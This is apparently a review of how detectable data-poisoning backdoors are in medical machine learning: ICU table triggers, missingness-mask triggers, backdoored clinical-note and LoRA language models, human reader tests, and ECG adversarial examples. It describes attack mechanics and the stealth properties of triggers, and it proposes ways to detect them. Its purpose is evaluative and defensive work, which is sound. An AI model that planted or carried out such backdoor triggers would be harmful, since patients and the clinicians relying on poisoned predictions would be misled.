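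He et al. list seven properties of an imperceptible change to a table. The change should stay close to the original values, alter few of them, deviate little from the data's distribution, avoid variables that normally vary little, leave fixed attributes unchanged, produce only possible values, and keep related values consistent with each other. They use Mahalanobis distance to measure only the third property, and they assessed the last three by inspecting individual cases. By their standard, a trigger that alters nearly every measured cell does poorly on the number of altered values.

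The following checks could expose broken relations. The 2021 paper reports none of them, so the frequencies below are estimates that assume a plausible spread for each variable.

**Blood pressure.** *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results in tracking changes* describes how researchers calculate three pressures from a continuous recording. Systolic pressure is the highest value in a heartbeat, diastolic pressure is the lowest, and mean pressure is the average over time, so the mean must lie between the other two. A patient might have a pressure of 120 over 80 and a mean of 93. If the trigger adds 8 to the diastolic pressure and subtracts 6 from the mean, the recorded mean of 87 is below the diastolic pressure of 88, which is impossible for a single heartbeat.

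Suppose the systolic, diastolic and mean pressures have standard deviations of 20, 14 and 15 mmHg between patients. A random trigger would then push this patient's mean below the diastolic pressure, which is impossible, in 1% to 2% of hours. For a patient with 90 over 60 and a mean of 70, the share would be about 5%. Unusual combinations would be fairly common, because the trigger would move the mean away from its usual place, a third of the way up from diastolic to systolic, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 mmHg. A shift of that size is nearly enough to produce the odd mean of 99 beside 120 over 80 in the earlier example.

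Clinical researchers already use checks of this kind. The anaesthesia trial *Continuous versus bolus norepinephrine administration and arterial blood pressure stability* treated a heartbeat as an artefact if its systolic pressure was less than 5 mmHg above the diastolic. *PVRI‐GoDeep* (Fuenderich, Yogeswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of more than 45,000 people, most of them with high blood pressure in the lungs. The registry checks whether systolic, diastolic and mean pressures in the pulmonary artery are consistent. Doctors review the sets that fail, and the registry keeps the values unless the doctors identify an error, so some altered values could remain in the data.

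Clean data can also break the rule. The intensive-care benchmark keeps only the latest reading of each variable in an hour, so the three pressures recorded for that hour may come from different moments. A curator would need to know how often clean stays break the rule before treating a violation as suspicious.

The total Glasgow coma scale score is the sum of the eye, verbal and motor scores, as *Those who speak survive* explains. The benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues includes all four as separate variables. A fully conscious patient scores 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 15. With an independent pattern for each variable, the trigger could lower the total to 14 and leave the three component scores unchanged.

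This mismatch would probably occur more often than an impossible blood pressure, because the total must equal the sum of its parts exactly. If totals vary between patients with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the attacker rounds to whole numbers, the trigger would change the total by at least one point in about 60% of hours (fewer if scores can't exceed their maximum). The parts would change less often because their ranges are narrower. Without rounding, fractions would appear in a column of whole numbers, which would be even easier to find.

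The check works only if the file contains a separately recorded total. The newer database MIMIC-IV has no such field, so *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients* added up the parts, which produces a total that always matches them. Staff had charted all three parts at the same time in 99.3% of that study's records, which suggests that mismatched times would explain few failed checks in clean data.

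Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, and an inspired oxygen fraction of 0.19 would be strange in a hospital because room air contains 21% oxygen. Many patients are close to these limits, so a small shift can take them across. Joe and colleagues don't mention any step that keeps values within range. A constant 3 cm shift in height is harder to judge, because it looks steady within one stay and would show up only against another record of the same patient. Even a mismatch between records would be weak evidence of tampering, since height is often wrong in clean records. The review *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* attributes these errors to separate entries for estimated, reported and measured height.

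Other attacks on tabular data have similar weaknesses. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that attacks that ignore such constraints often produce unrealistic records, and that even models trained to imitate whole tables reproduce complex relations between variables poorly.

### Later tests of the trigger

Joe and colleagues' trigger was far less crude than the noise they compared it with, because it accounts for the scale of each variable, keeps steady values steady and doesn't invent measurements. They also had no agreed standard to meet. Four years later, *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, noted that there was still no accepted measure. It suggests that a good one should score both the similarity of individual values and the relations between them, and says that defining those relations for patient data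 may require a specialist. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) points out that nobody had compared the measures proposed so far with human judgement, or with each other.

The only later test of the trigger seems to be a 2022 study by Joe and colleagues, which shares three authors with the 2021 paper. It compares how well the earlier trigger and a new one, based on the pattern of missing values, succeed. To reach 98% success on the simplest model, the earlier trigger needed a poisoning rate of 3%, while the new one needed 0.4%. Joe and colleagues explain that added noise is less constant, so it is harder for a model to learn.

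The 2022 paper's abstract describes existing attacks that change input values as "detectable relatively easily", although the 2021 paper had called its own attack of this type hard to detect. Neither statement is based on a detection experiment. The 2022 study didn't run a detector on the earlier trigger or show the altered records to inspectors, and no independent group appears to have published a replication.

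However, the difference in poisoning rates does affect detection, because relabelling survivors as deaths raises the share of deaths in the training file. A 3% rate would raise that share from about 13.5% to 16.5%, while a 0.4% rate would raise it only to 13.9%.

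## How was an altered pattern of missing values judged hard to detect?

In 2022, Joe and colleagues introduced a trigger that consists of the pattern of filled and empty cells in a record. In 2021, they had left empty cells unchanged because they expected an unrealistic pattern of gaps to make poisoned records easy to detect. The 2022 attack alters that pattern, so its imperceptibility depends on whether an artificial pattern of gaps looks real.

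### Why models read the gaps

Gaps in a patient's record are informative. A missing laboratory result often means that staff suspected no abnormality and didn't order the test, as *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* explains. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) used MIMIC-III to predict death within the next 12 hours from only how often staff took each reading and how many hours passed without one. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the clinical values alone and 0.86 for both together.

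Many models therefore take the missingness mask as an input. The neural networks of Harutyunyan and colleagues receive 76 numbers for each hour, 17 of which are mask entries. Without the mask, a network couldn't tell a heart rate of 86 that a nurse recorded from the 86 that the software inserts by default.

To poison a record, the attacker changes its label and replaces its mask with the trigger mask. The attacker deletes readings where the trigger mask has a zero and fills empty cells where it has a one, using the benchmark software's rule for filling gaps.

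### Why a random pattern looks wrong

An attacker could choose the zeros and ones at random, keeping the usual 57% of cells empty. Joe and colleagues rejected this because human investigators might notice the result. In *Compound Density Networks for Risk Prediction using Electronic Health Records*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2022) calculated how often each of the 17 variables is missing in the first 48 hours of a stay. The table shows why investigators might notice by comparing the number of readings these rates imply with the number in a random mask.

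| Variable | Share missing | Readings in 48 hours, clean data | Readings in 48 hours, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 26.8% | 35 | 21 |
| Systolic pressure | 30.9% | 33 | 21 |
| Temperature | 78.1% | 11 | 21 |
| Glucose | 83.0% | 8 | 21 |
| Weight | 97.9% | 1 | 21 |
| Height | 99.8% | 0.1 | 21 |

(Across all 17 variables, these rates average 68% rather than 57%, so the two groups probably counted gaps differently.)

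A random mask would show a patient's height as measured 21 times in two days, which no intensive-care unit does. Shi and colleagues note that staff often measure systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure at the same time, but a random mask would show only one or two of the three as measured in about 73% of hours.

Joe and colleagues instead generated masks with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to imitate examples. The first network compresses a clean mask into a short list of numbers, and the second is trained to rebuild the mask from that list. Training also pushes the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution, so the attacker can draw a new list from that distribution and use the second network to turn it into a mask that resembles a real one but belongs to no actual patient. After ten rounds of training, the researchers considered the generated masks sufficiently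 similar to clean ones.

They don't report how often each variable appears in the generated masks, or whether the three blood pressures stay together.

### Success with few poisoned records

The experiments covered a linear model, a multilayer perceptron and two recurrent networks. The researchers ran each setting ten times, each with a new mask and a new random choice of records. *Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models of Electronic Health Records* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022), the version submitted to the journal, reports 97% to 99% success across all four models at the 0.4% poisoning rate that gave 98% on the linear model.

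Joe and colleagues measured clean-data performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted deaths that are correct, and recall is the share of actual deaths that the model predicts. Random guessing scores about 0.115, the share of patients in the test set who died. The attack lowered the score by about 0.01 on average for clean records. For triggered records, the drop was as much as 0.45, to below random guessing.

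A developer would probably not notice a loss of 0.01, since they would normally have no unpoisoned copy of the model to compare with. The test set is also small, which Harutyunyan and colleagues give as the reason most differences between their own models on this task were not statistically significant.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, also changed little. The clean and poisoned models' calibration curves differed most at a predicted risk of 48%, where the gap was 0.04, or four deaths per 100 patients. This gap would also be hard to recognise as tampering, because the logistic regression of Harutyunyan and colleagues consistently overestimated the risk of death even with clean training data.

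The attack was more visible when it aimed at missed detections and the poisoning rate was 5%. At that rate, the attacker had to relabel more than a third of the deaths as survivors, because deaths made up only 13.5% of the training records, and performance on clean records fell. Joe and colleagues point out that a rate of 2% or less was enough for the attack and avoided this loss.

### The similarity test

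To test whether the masks look real, the researchers took 100 clean, 100 generated and 100 random masks and compared each with all the others. They used cosine similarity, which for masks is:

similarity = cells measured in both ÷ √(cells measured in the first × cells measured in the second)

Two masks with 350 measured cells each, 210 of them in the same places, have a similarity of 0.60. Identical masks score 1.

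The generated masks were more similar to the clean masks than the random masks were. Joe and colleagues also set two thresholds based on how similar the clean masks were to each other. Half of the clean-to-clean comparisons exceeded the first threshold, as did 45% of the comparisons between clean and generated masks. They report that 81% of the clean-to-generated comparisons exceeded the second threshold, which they call the 75th percentile. Because more comparisons exceeded it, the second threshold must be lower than the first, so "75th percentile" must mean the value that 75% of clean-to-clean comparisons exceed.

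If the generated masks resembled clean masks exactly as clean masks resemble each other, the two shares would be 0.50 and 0.75. The reported shares, 0.45 and 0.81, are fairly close. However, 36% of the comparisons with generated masks fell between the two thresholds, rather than the expected 25%, and fewer than expected fell at each extreme. This could happen if the autoencoder produces mostly typical masks, which would help a single altered record blend in.

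The test supports only the claim that a generated mask overlaps with clean masks about as much as clean masks overlap with each other. If we use the rates from Liu and colleagues and treat the cells as independent, about 94% of the expected overlap between two clean masks comes from heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and the three blood pressures, so rare measurements barely affect it. A nurse would find 48 hourly height readings absurd, but adding them to a mask with 350 measured cells would lower its similarity to a clean mask without any heights by only about 6%.

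Research on synthetic health data offers stricter tests. *CDMT-EHR* (2026) trains a classifier to tell real patient records from generated ones, which can reveal differences that nobody thought to measure. *OmniSynth* (2026) notes that most measures of such data ignore missing values or drop incomplete records, and proposes four measures for comparing patterns of missingness.

Cosine similarity also ignores the values themselves. According to *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026), realistic laboratory records must reproduce when tests occur, how they cluster in bursts and how their timing relates to the results. A mask typical of a critically ill patient could look odd alongside a stable patient's readings, and Joe and colleagues' test could not detect this mismatch.

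They nevertheless conclude that their trigger data was "very unlikely to be detected by manual inspection", but they had no one inspect the data, so they report no detection rate for nurses, data curators or anyone else.

The attack would also be easy to detect for an observer who has the original record. Two unrelated clean masks should have a similarity of about 0.6, by the same rough estimate from the rates of Liu and colleagues. If both have 350 measured cells, replacing one with the other means deleting 140 real readings and inventing 140 others, which changes about a third of the table. An auditor who compared the file with the hospital's source system would find many invented readings.

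### Dozens of copies of the same mask

The similarity test compares 100 different generated masks, but a poisoned training file contains many copies of just one, because Joe and colleagues built a new mask for each run and used it throughout. The model learns the trigger from this repetition.

If a developer sets aside 15% of the training patients for validation, as the benchmark does, about 15,200 stays remain for training. A poisoning rate of 0.4% would then put the same 816-cell mask in about 61 records, or 72 if the rate applies to all 17,903 training stays. At a rate of 2%, at least 300 records would share the mask.

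Joe and colleagues don't report how many clean stays share a mask, but exact duplicates should be rare. Staff measure glucose in about eight of the 48 hours, and there are about 377 million ways to choose those eight hours. A file of 15,200 stays has only about 116 million pairs. If every patient had eight glucose readings at random times, we would expect fewer than one pair to match on glucose, and any such pair would still have to match on the other 16 variables.

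Staff may take measurements on a schedule, such as checking glucose every four or six hours, which makes matching masks more likely. Two nearly empty records could also easily have the same mask, so a few duplicates wouldn't prove tampering. But 61 well-filled records with identical masks, all labelled as deaths, would be very hard to explain by chance.

A curator could look for such a group by converting the records to hourly tables and counting identical masks, which requires neither a clean reference set nor knowledge of the trigger. The original files list readings at irregular times, which would hide the repetition without this conversion. An attacker might vary the mask slightly from record to record, but a search for near-duplicates could still find the group. Greater variation would make the mask less constant, and that constancy is what makes the attack efficient.

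Duplicate masks are less suspicious in other kinds of data. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, examined 20 real data sets and found that in 18 of them, the ten most common patterns of missing values covered more than 80% of the rows. One table with 36 columns had 68 billion possible patterns but contained only nine. In a narrow table with one value per variable, dozens of poisoned records could share a mask with hundreds of clean ones. The duplicate check is powerful for intensive-care data because each mask covers 48 hours.

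Joe and colleagues also tested a version that targets only patients who weigh more than 80 kg. To stop the trigger from working on lighter patients, they added the mask to some lighter patients' records and left the labels correct. Comparing labels with the source tables would miss these records, but counting masks would find them.

### Readings that repeat

The invented readings offer another way to find poisoned records. If the trigger mask marks heart rate as measured about as often as clean masks do, the attacker would have to fill nine or ten empty heart-rate cells in a typical record. Each invented reading would exactly repeat the one before it, or equal the default of 86 if there was no earlier reading.

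These repeats look normal once the software has filled the table's gaps, because it also fills them by repeating the previous value. Only the mask marks the repeats as real measurements. A curator would therefore have to check the values against the mask and count how often a value marked as measured equals the one before it.

Clean records contain repeats too. Oxygen saturation can stay at 98% for hours, and the inspired oxygen setting can also go hours without changing. It would be much stranger for heart rate, respiratory rate and all three blood pressures to repeat in the same hour. This could happen often in poisoned records, since staff tend to record vital signs together and their gaps tend to coincide.

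Default values could reveal the poisoning even more clearly. If the trigger mask includes blood pressure in the first hour, every poisoned record that originally lacked it would show a systolic pressure of 118, a diastolic of 59 and a mean of 77. These readings are plausible for one patient, but not for a whole group to share in the same hour. Joe and colleagues didn't count repeated or default values, so it is unknown how clearly they would stand out in MIMIC-III.

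### Models that ignore the mask

The main limitation that Joe and colleagues acknowledge is that the attack is difficult against models that don't take the mask as an input. The developer decides whether to include the mask, and an attacker who only alters the data can't change that.

Leaving out the mask may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the study by Shi and colleagues, adding measurement patterns to the clinical values improved performance by only 0.01, and Muller and colleagues found that adding a mask after filling the gaps often made predictions worse on their real data sets. Other designs use a coarser record of which values are missing. The logistic regression of Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, receives the number of readings in seven stretches of the stay instead of an hourly mask. Some newer models read a record as a list of times, variables and values, as *Learning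 Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) describes. These models have no separate mask, but they might still learn the trigger because the list shows which readings exist. Joe and colleagues did not test such a model.

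## Can human readers pick out altered records?

Neither intensive-care study by Joe and colleagues had independent readers inspect the altered records. A reader test, in which people try to tell altered records from clean ones, would show directly whether people notice the changes. Researchers have run such tests on poisoned images and text, and on medical images they had tampered with or generated.

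### Building a fair test

A reader test has to be blinded, meaning the readers don't know in advance which records are altered. Clean and altered records must also be prepared the same way. If only the altered ones show blood pressure to one decimal place, readers can pick them out without noticing the trigger.

In a forced-choice test, the reader must pick the altered record from a pair or group. A reader who guesses will be right 50% of the time with pairs and 20% with groups of five. Rating scales have no such baseline. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists each rated 180 brain images from 1 (likely fake) to 5 (real), and the 30 real images scored only slightly higher than the AI-generated ones. The radiologists evidently found the difference hard to see, but average ratings don't measure how often they would have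 picked out a generated image.

Judging one record at a time is closer to real work, but the score then depends on the share of records that are altered. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists judge 1,600 chest X-rays, 80% of them generated by AI models. The radiologists recognised 45.0% of the generated images and accepted 92.4% of the real ones. Overall they were right 54.5% of the time, whereas someone who called every image fake would have been right 80% of the time. The average of the two rates, 68.7%, is more informative because it is the score these radiologists would get in the earlier coin-toss game, where half of the records are altered.

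What the researchers tell the readers also matters. A test without a warning imitates the situation of a clinician who isn't expecting tampering and can notice it only while doing something else. To imitate the situation of an auditor, who looks for tampering, researchers have to warn the readers and brief them on what triggers look like. The readers should also be familiar with the type of record, since a student who has never seen an intensive-care chart may not find 48 hourly height readings strange.

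A few crudely altered records make a useful control. If readers miss even those, they may have missed the subtle ones only because they were careless or the display was poor.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that each trial shows a pair of records, and that a reader can really find the altered one 60% of the time. Over *n* trials, the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution:

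probability of exactly k correct answers = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the reader's true success rate, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. To conclude that a reader isn't guessing, we could require a score that a guesser would reach no more than 5% of the time. In a test with 20 trials, the lowest such score is 15. A guesser gets at least 15 right in 2.1% of tests, and at least 14 right in 5.8%.

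The reader with a true rate of 60% would reach 15 in only 13% of tests. In the other 87%, the researchers would find no evidence that the reader could see anything. Longer tests do better:

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance that a 60% reader reaches this score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% |
| 158 | 90 | 80% |
| 200 | 113 | 86% |

Failing to beat chance in a small test is weak evidence that a trigger is invisible. If a reader gets 10 of 20 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 30% to 70%. To show that a trigger is imperceptible, researchers should choose a detection rate to rule out and check that the whole interval lies below it. If readers are guessing, a test needs about 620 trials to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 55%.

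These calculations treat every answer as independent, which is too optimistic when many people judge the same few records. Cronshaw and Williams asked 182 radiologists to judge 20 generated and 10 real medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they correctly identified 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant even with so many readers, probably because there were so few images. Only 24% of answers were correct for the most convincing fake, a head CT, so swapping a few images could noticeably change the average.

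### Poisoned images and text

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which people did no better than guessing at finding poisoned images, even after being told what backdoor triggers typically look like. The attack poisons artificial images that developers generate to enlarge a small training set, and it leaves the labels correct. Twenty participants tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They picked the wrong image 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45% of the time on three image collections, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

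Xiang and colleagues call this "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing, but give no test or interval. They used 200 groups per collection. If only one person had judged each group, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%. The reported rates aren't all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that all 20 participants judged every group. That would make 4,000 answers per collection and a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, perhaps more because the answers aren't independent. All three results are within that margin of 80%.

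This is good evidence that a typical participant couldn't see the trigger, but it doesn't rule out an exceptional reader. If one of the 20 had found the poisoned image 40% of the time while the others guessed, the average would have risen by only one point.

The poisoned models could recognise the same kind of trigger. The attack succeeded on 98% of triggered test images in the collection of small, low-resolution pictures, and on 72% and 40% in the other two collections. These results are measured evidence that models can detect triggers people tend to miss, which Nikulins and colleagues had only assumed for their black-pixel trigger.

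Researchers often use a similarity score instead of testing human readers because it is cheaper. But a small solid block in the middle of an image can get a similar score to faint noise spread across the whole image, even though anyone would notice the block.

With text, readers' success depended heavily on how well the trigger fitted the surrounding words. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues planted backdoors in four language models by altering small add-on modules that users download from public sites. Once for each backdoor, they asked 34 students, about half of them computer scientists, to pick the triggered text out of five by judging which sounded least natural.

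One of the models removes personal details from documents. Its trigger was a demand in capital letters to see all the private items, which the researchers added to ordinary text such as a note about a property dispute. The students picked it out 97.1% of the time, or 33 of 34. When the researchers replaced the demand with a bland reference to an official website, detection fell to 44.1%, or 15 of 34. That is still far above chance. If all 34 had been guessing, 15 or more would have been right only about once in 815 tests. The attack success rate hardly changed, from 82% to 80%, so the attack did not need such a conspicuous sentence.

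For a second model, which judges whether chatbot replies are safe, 8 of the 34 students (23.5%) found the reworded trigger. This is close to the 20% expected from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 40%. A test this small therefore cannot rule out a true detection rate of twice chance.

The third case was a medical chatbot that recommended a particular company's drug whenever a question involved a basketball player. The students did worse than chance, but people who only guessed would score below 20% in almost half of such tests, so the result is consistent with guessing. A question about a basketball injury is an ordinary medical question, so students who looked for odd wording had no reason to choose it.

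People and software can miss different triggers. Chen and colleagues also tried ONION, a program that looks for words that make a text less fluent. It flagged only 3.4% of the texts containing the demand in capital letters, though nearly every student had found that trigger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students knew that one text in five contained a trigger, while ONION had to judge each text separately. Still, an auditor who relied on ONION alone would have missed nearly all of these texts.

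### Radiologists and false images

The tests with medical experts used tampered or synthetic images and did not involve backdoors, since no model learned a hidden rule from the images. They still show how well experts recognise false data in material they read every day.

*CT-GAN* (2019) describes neural networks that add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if a radiologist diagnosed an added tumour as real or missed a cancer that they had removed. They reported success rates of 99.2% for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones. When the researchers asked afterwards, one radiologist mentioned some noise in one scan, and the other two had noticed nothing abnormal.

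The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for it in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added tumours and to 90% for removed ones. It is doubtful that the warning helped with removals, because the detailed results from the first trial show that the radiologists had already missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed.

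The radiologist who had mentioned the noise also noticed a pattern that revealed several added tumours in the second trial. In a control test, the same radiologist judged 10 scans into which the researchers had crudely pasted a tumour and 10 scans of real cancers. The radiologist called three of the real cancers fake but identified all 10 pasted tumours, so a trained reader can evidently detect crude tampering.

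*CT-GAN* argues that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely. But they agreed on diagnoses, and one was better than the other two at detecting the tampering. The second trial had only five scans of each kind, too few to tell how much of this difference was luck.

Later studies have used more readers and fully synthetic images. Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists from six countries to assess 154 X-rays, half of them generated with ChatGPT, without telling them the study's purpose. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed unprompted that the set contained AI-generated images, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The often-quoted 41% is therefore the share of radiologists who noticed, not the share of fakes they found. After a warning, the radiologists classified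 75% of the images correctly (confidence interval 68% to 81%).

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that radiologists' individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Each radiologist judged 154 images, and 88 correct answers (57%) are enough to rule out guessing at the 5% significance level, so even the lowest scorer could probably tell some of the images apart. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, and Cronshaw and Williams found the same. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most senior radiologist would be the best at spotting altered images.

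Readers did much better when they had a real image for comparison. Wang and colleagues took X-rays that AI models had made by editing normal images. When a radiologist had failed to recognise one as generated, the researchers showed it to the same radiologist again, next to a real X-ray of the same disease from a different patient. The radiologists then picked out 79% of the images from one model and 84% of those from another, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the image a second time, but the result suggests that curators should inspect doubtful records beside clean ones.

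These rates are hard to apply to backdoors. A generated X-ray is entirely artificial, so a reader has many chances to notice a flaw, while a trigger may change only a small or faint part of a real image. On the other hand, a false tumour is designed to look like natural anatomy, and a trigger doesn't have to resemble anything. Warned radiologists were 70% to 80% accurate, and they would probably do worse than that with subtle triggers and better with crude ones.

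### When altered records are rare

Altered items made up at least a fifth of the material in each of these tests, and more than four fifths in some. The attack on missing values required poisoning only 0.4% of the training records, about 61 of 15,200. If a curator picks 100 records at random from such a file, there is a 67% chance that none is poisoned.

The radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues recognised 45% of the false images and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real ones. If the curator read the whole file with the same accuracy, they would flag about 27 poisoned records and 1,150 clean ones, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. At one minute per record, the reading would take more than 250 hours. Wang and colleagues warn that a judgement of "synthetic" would be less reliable where fakes are rare, and that the high share of fakes in their test may have affected how alert the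 readers were.

But a curator may need to find only one poisoned record. If the hospital's source system is available, someone can check the flagged records against it, and a single confirmed alteration would justify comparing the entire file. A reader who recognises only 5% of poisoned records would still have about a 96% chance of flagging at least one of the 61. Human inspection can therefore be useful even when readers perform poorly on single records, provided they read enough of them and can check their suspicions.

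### Clinical notes that nobody reads

Some triggers are easy for a reader to see. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that predict death in intensive care from the written notes in MIMIC-III. The triggers were meaningless letter pairs, such as "mn" and "cf", inserted into the notes. Across four language models, the attack succeeded on 88% to 91% of triggered inputs. On clean notes, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was at most 0.01 lower than the unpoisoned model's.

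Lyu and colleagues call the backdoor covert because the models keep their accuracy on clean notes. This hides the backdoor from a developer who checks accuracy, but it doesn't hide the letters from someone who reads the note. A doctor would see them, just as the students saw the sentence in capitals, but might not suspect anything, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and typing errors, and "cf" can stand for cystic fibrosis. A doctor might well take one stray "cf" for a slip, but wouldn't if it appeared in hundreds of unrelated notes.

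The attack also changes how the model trains, so the attacker would normally be the one who trains it. A hospital that buys the finished model may never receive the poisoned notes. Its staff could then inspect only the triggered note, and a program might pass that note to the model before anyone had read it. The trigger's concealment depends on people not reading the notes, which hospitals can change more easily than the limits of human vision.

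### What a test of intensive-care tables would require

All of these readers judged images or text. Judging a table of vital signs is a different task, because people don't usually read 816 cells as a picture or a sentence. Whether they notice an alteration could depend on how the table is displayed. A nurse who sees numbers may notice a mean blood pressure below the diastolic, which would be almost invisible in a colour plot of the whole stay.

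A fair test of the trigger that Joe and colleagues introduced in 2021 would be fairly quick to run. After a briefing on impossible values and broken relations between variables, intensive-care nurses could look at pairs of survivors' records and pick the one in each pair that contains the trigger. The two records would have to come from different patients, since a curator rarely has the original version of an altered record. Ruling out a detection rate of 55% would take 620 trials, or somewhat more if the nurses' answers were not independent. Twenty nurses could complete 620 trials by judging 31 different pairs each, which would take each nurse about an hour at two minutes per pair.

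Showing readers one record at a time would test only whether they can spot a single altered record. To test whether people can detect poisoning in a whole training file, researchers would have to give curators complete sets of records, some poisoned and some clean, and ask which sets contain an attack. Curators could then sort the records, count values and compare patients, which readers of single records can't do.

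## How far can visual inspection of ECG and EEG signals be trusted?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and an electroencephalogram (EEG) the brain's. Clinicians read both as pictures, which may make an altered trace easier to notice than an altered table of 816 cells. A trigger can still go unnoticed because the change is too small for the display to show, because it looks like ordinary interference, or because nobody looks at the trace. Papers that call a poisoned signal stealthy often don't say which of these they mean, although the remedies differ (enlarging a trace, for example, helps only if someone looks at it).

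### What a trace shows

ECG paper has a standard scale of 10 mm per millivolt and usually moves at 25 mm per second. The tall spike of a heartbeat is roughly 1 millivolt, so it stands about 10 mm high. A change of 10 microvolts is far smaller:

0.01 millivolts × 10 mm per millivolt = 0.1 mm

The change is thinner than the printed line. But digital recorders typically store voltages in steps of a few microvolts, so the change is still recorded in the file and is passed to any model that takes the file as input.

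EEG signals are much weaker than ECG signals, so readers enlarge them more. At a common setting of 7 microvolts per millimetre, the same 10 microvolts would be 1.4 mm high. A reader could see that on a flat trace, but might miss it on a page of 20 fluctuating traces.

The reader also sees only a short stretch of signal. When a ten-second ECG from 12 leads (12 electrical views of the heart) is printed in three rows of four, each lead is shown for 2.5 seconds, or about three heartbeats. Layouts vary, as *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* illustrates. One of its examples has neither a grid nor a calibration mark, so a reader could not measure a voltage on it, let alone a small change in one.

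Filters remove part of the signal before anyone sees it. Breathing and electrode movement make the baseline drift slowly, and muscles add fast noise. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, therefore keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 100 cycles per second (Hz). If a display applies such a filter but the model receives the unfiltered recording, a trigger outside that range reaches the model without appearing on the display.

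Clinicians then judge what remains by fairly coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats and the shape of the small wave before each spike. A faint pattern added to the trace changes these features little, which helps clinicians reach the right diagnosis but also means they have no particular reason to notice the pattern. Strong interference, however, is an established cause of error for both clinicians and software, according to *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*.

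### Two clinicians and 100 pairs of ECGs

The best evidence on what clinicians notice comes from a study of adversarial examples, not backdoors. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used 8,528 single-lead recordings lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute. A neural network classified them as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms or noise.

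Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *ECGadv* that image attacks don't carry over directly to ECGs, partly because people view the two differently. One standard image attack left square steps in the ECG traces, which no heart produces. Han and colleagues removed the steps by averaging each change to the signal with neighbouring changes in time. The smoothed attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly.

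An internal medicine specialist and a specialist in heart rhythms then compared originals with altered versions. They judged whether the two traces in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same diagnostic class, and on average said yes for 246.5 pairs. In a separate task, they tried to pick out the altered trace, and succeeded for 95% of 100 pairs with crude alterations and 62% of another 100 with smoothed ones. The rhythm specialist scored 65% on the smoothed traces and the other clinician 59%.

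Han and colleagues describe the smoothed signals as "indistinguishable to cardiologists", but their result contradicts this and shows only that the changes were hard to see. Each clinician must have judged all 100 pairs, because neither 65% nor 59% of 50 is a whole number. Someone guessing would get at least 59 of 100 right less than 5% of the time, so both clinicians beat chance, the rhythm specialist clearly. If we pool their answers, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 55% to 68%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

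The word seems to rest on the first task, where the clinicians disagreed with the original class for only 1.4% of pairs. That result shows that the alteration left the clinical meaning intact, but not that it went unnoticed, since a clinician can see a strange wobble and still diagnose a normal rhythm. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) repeats the 1.4% in its account of the journal version and adds that the attack would need direct access to the data. The abstract of that version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, still calls adversarial examples "undetectable to the human eye".

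It is also unclear how the traces were displayed. Han and colleagues capped each change at 10 units without naming the unit. If it was the microvolt, even the crude changes were at most 0.1 mm high at the standard scale. The clinicians could hardly have found 95% of them without an enlarged display, and might have done much worse on an ordinary printout. They also saw the original beside the altered trace, and few curators would have the original. Under the usual model of such judgements, 62% correct on pairs corresponds to about 59% correct for a reader who sees one trace at a time, when half the traces are altered.

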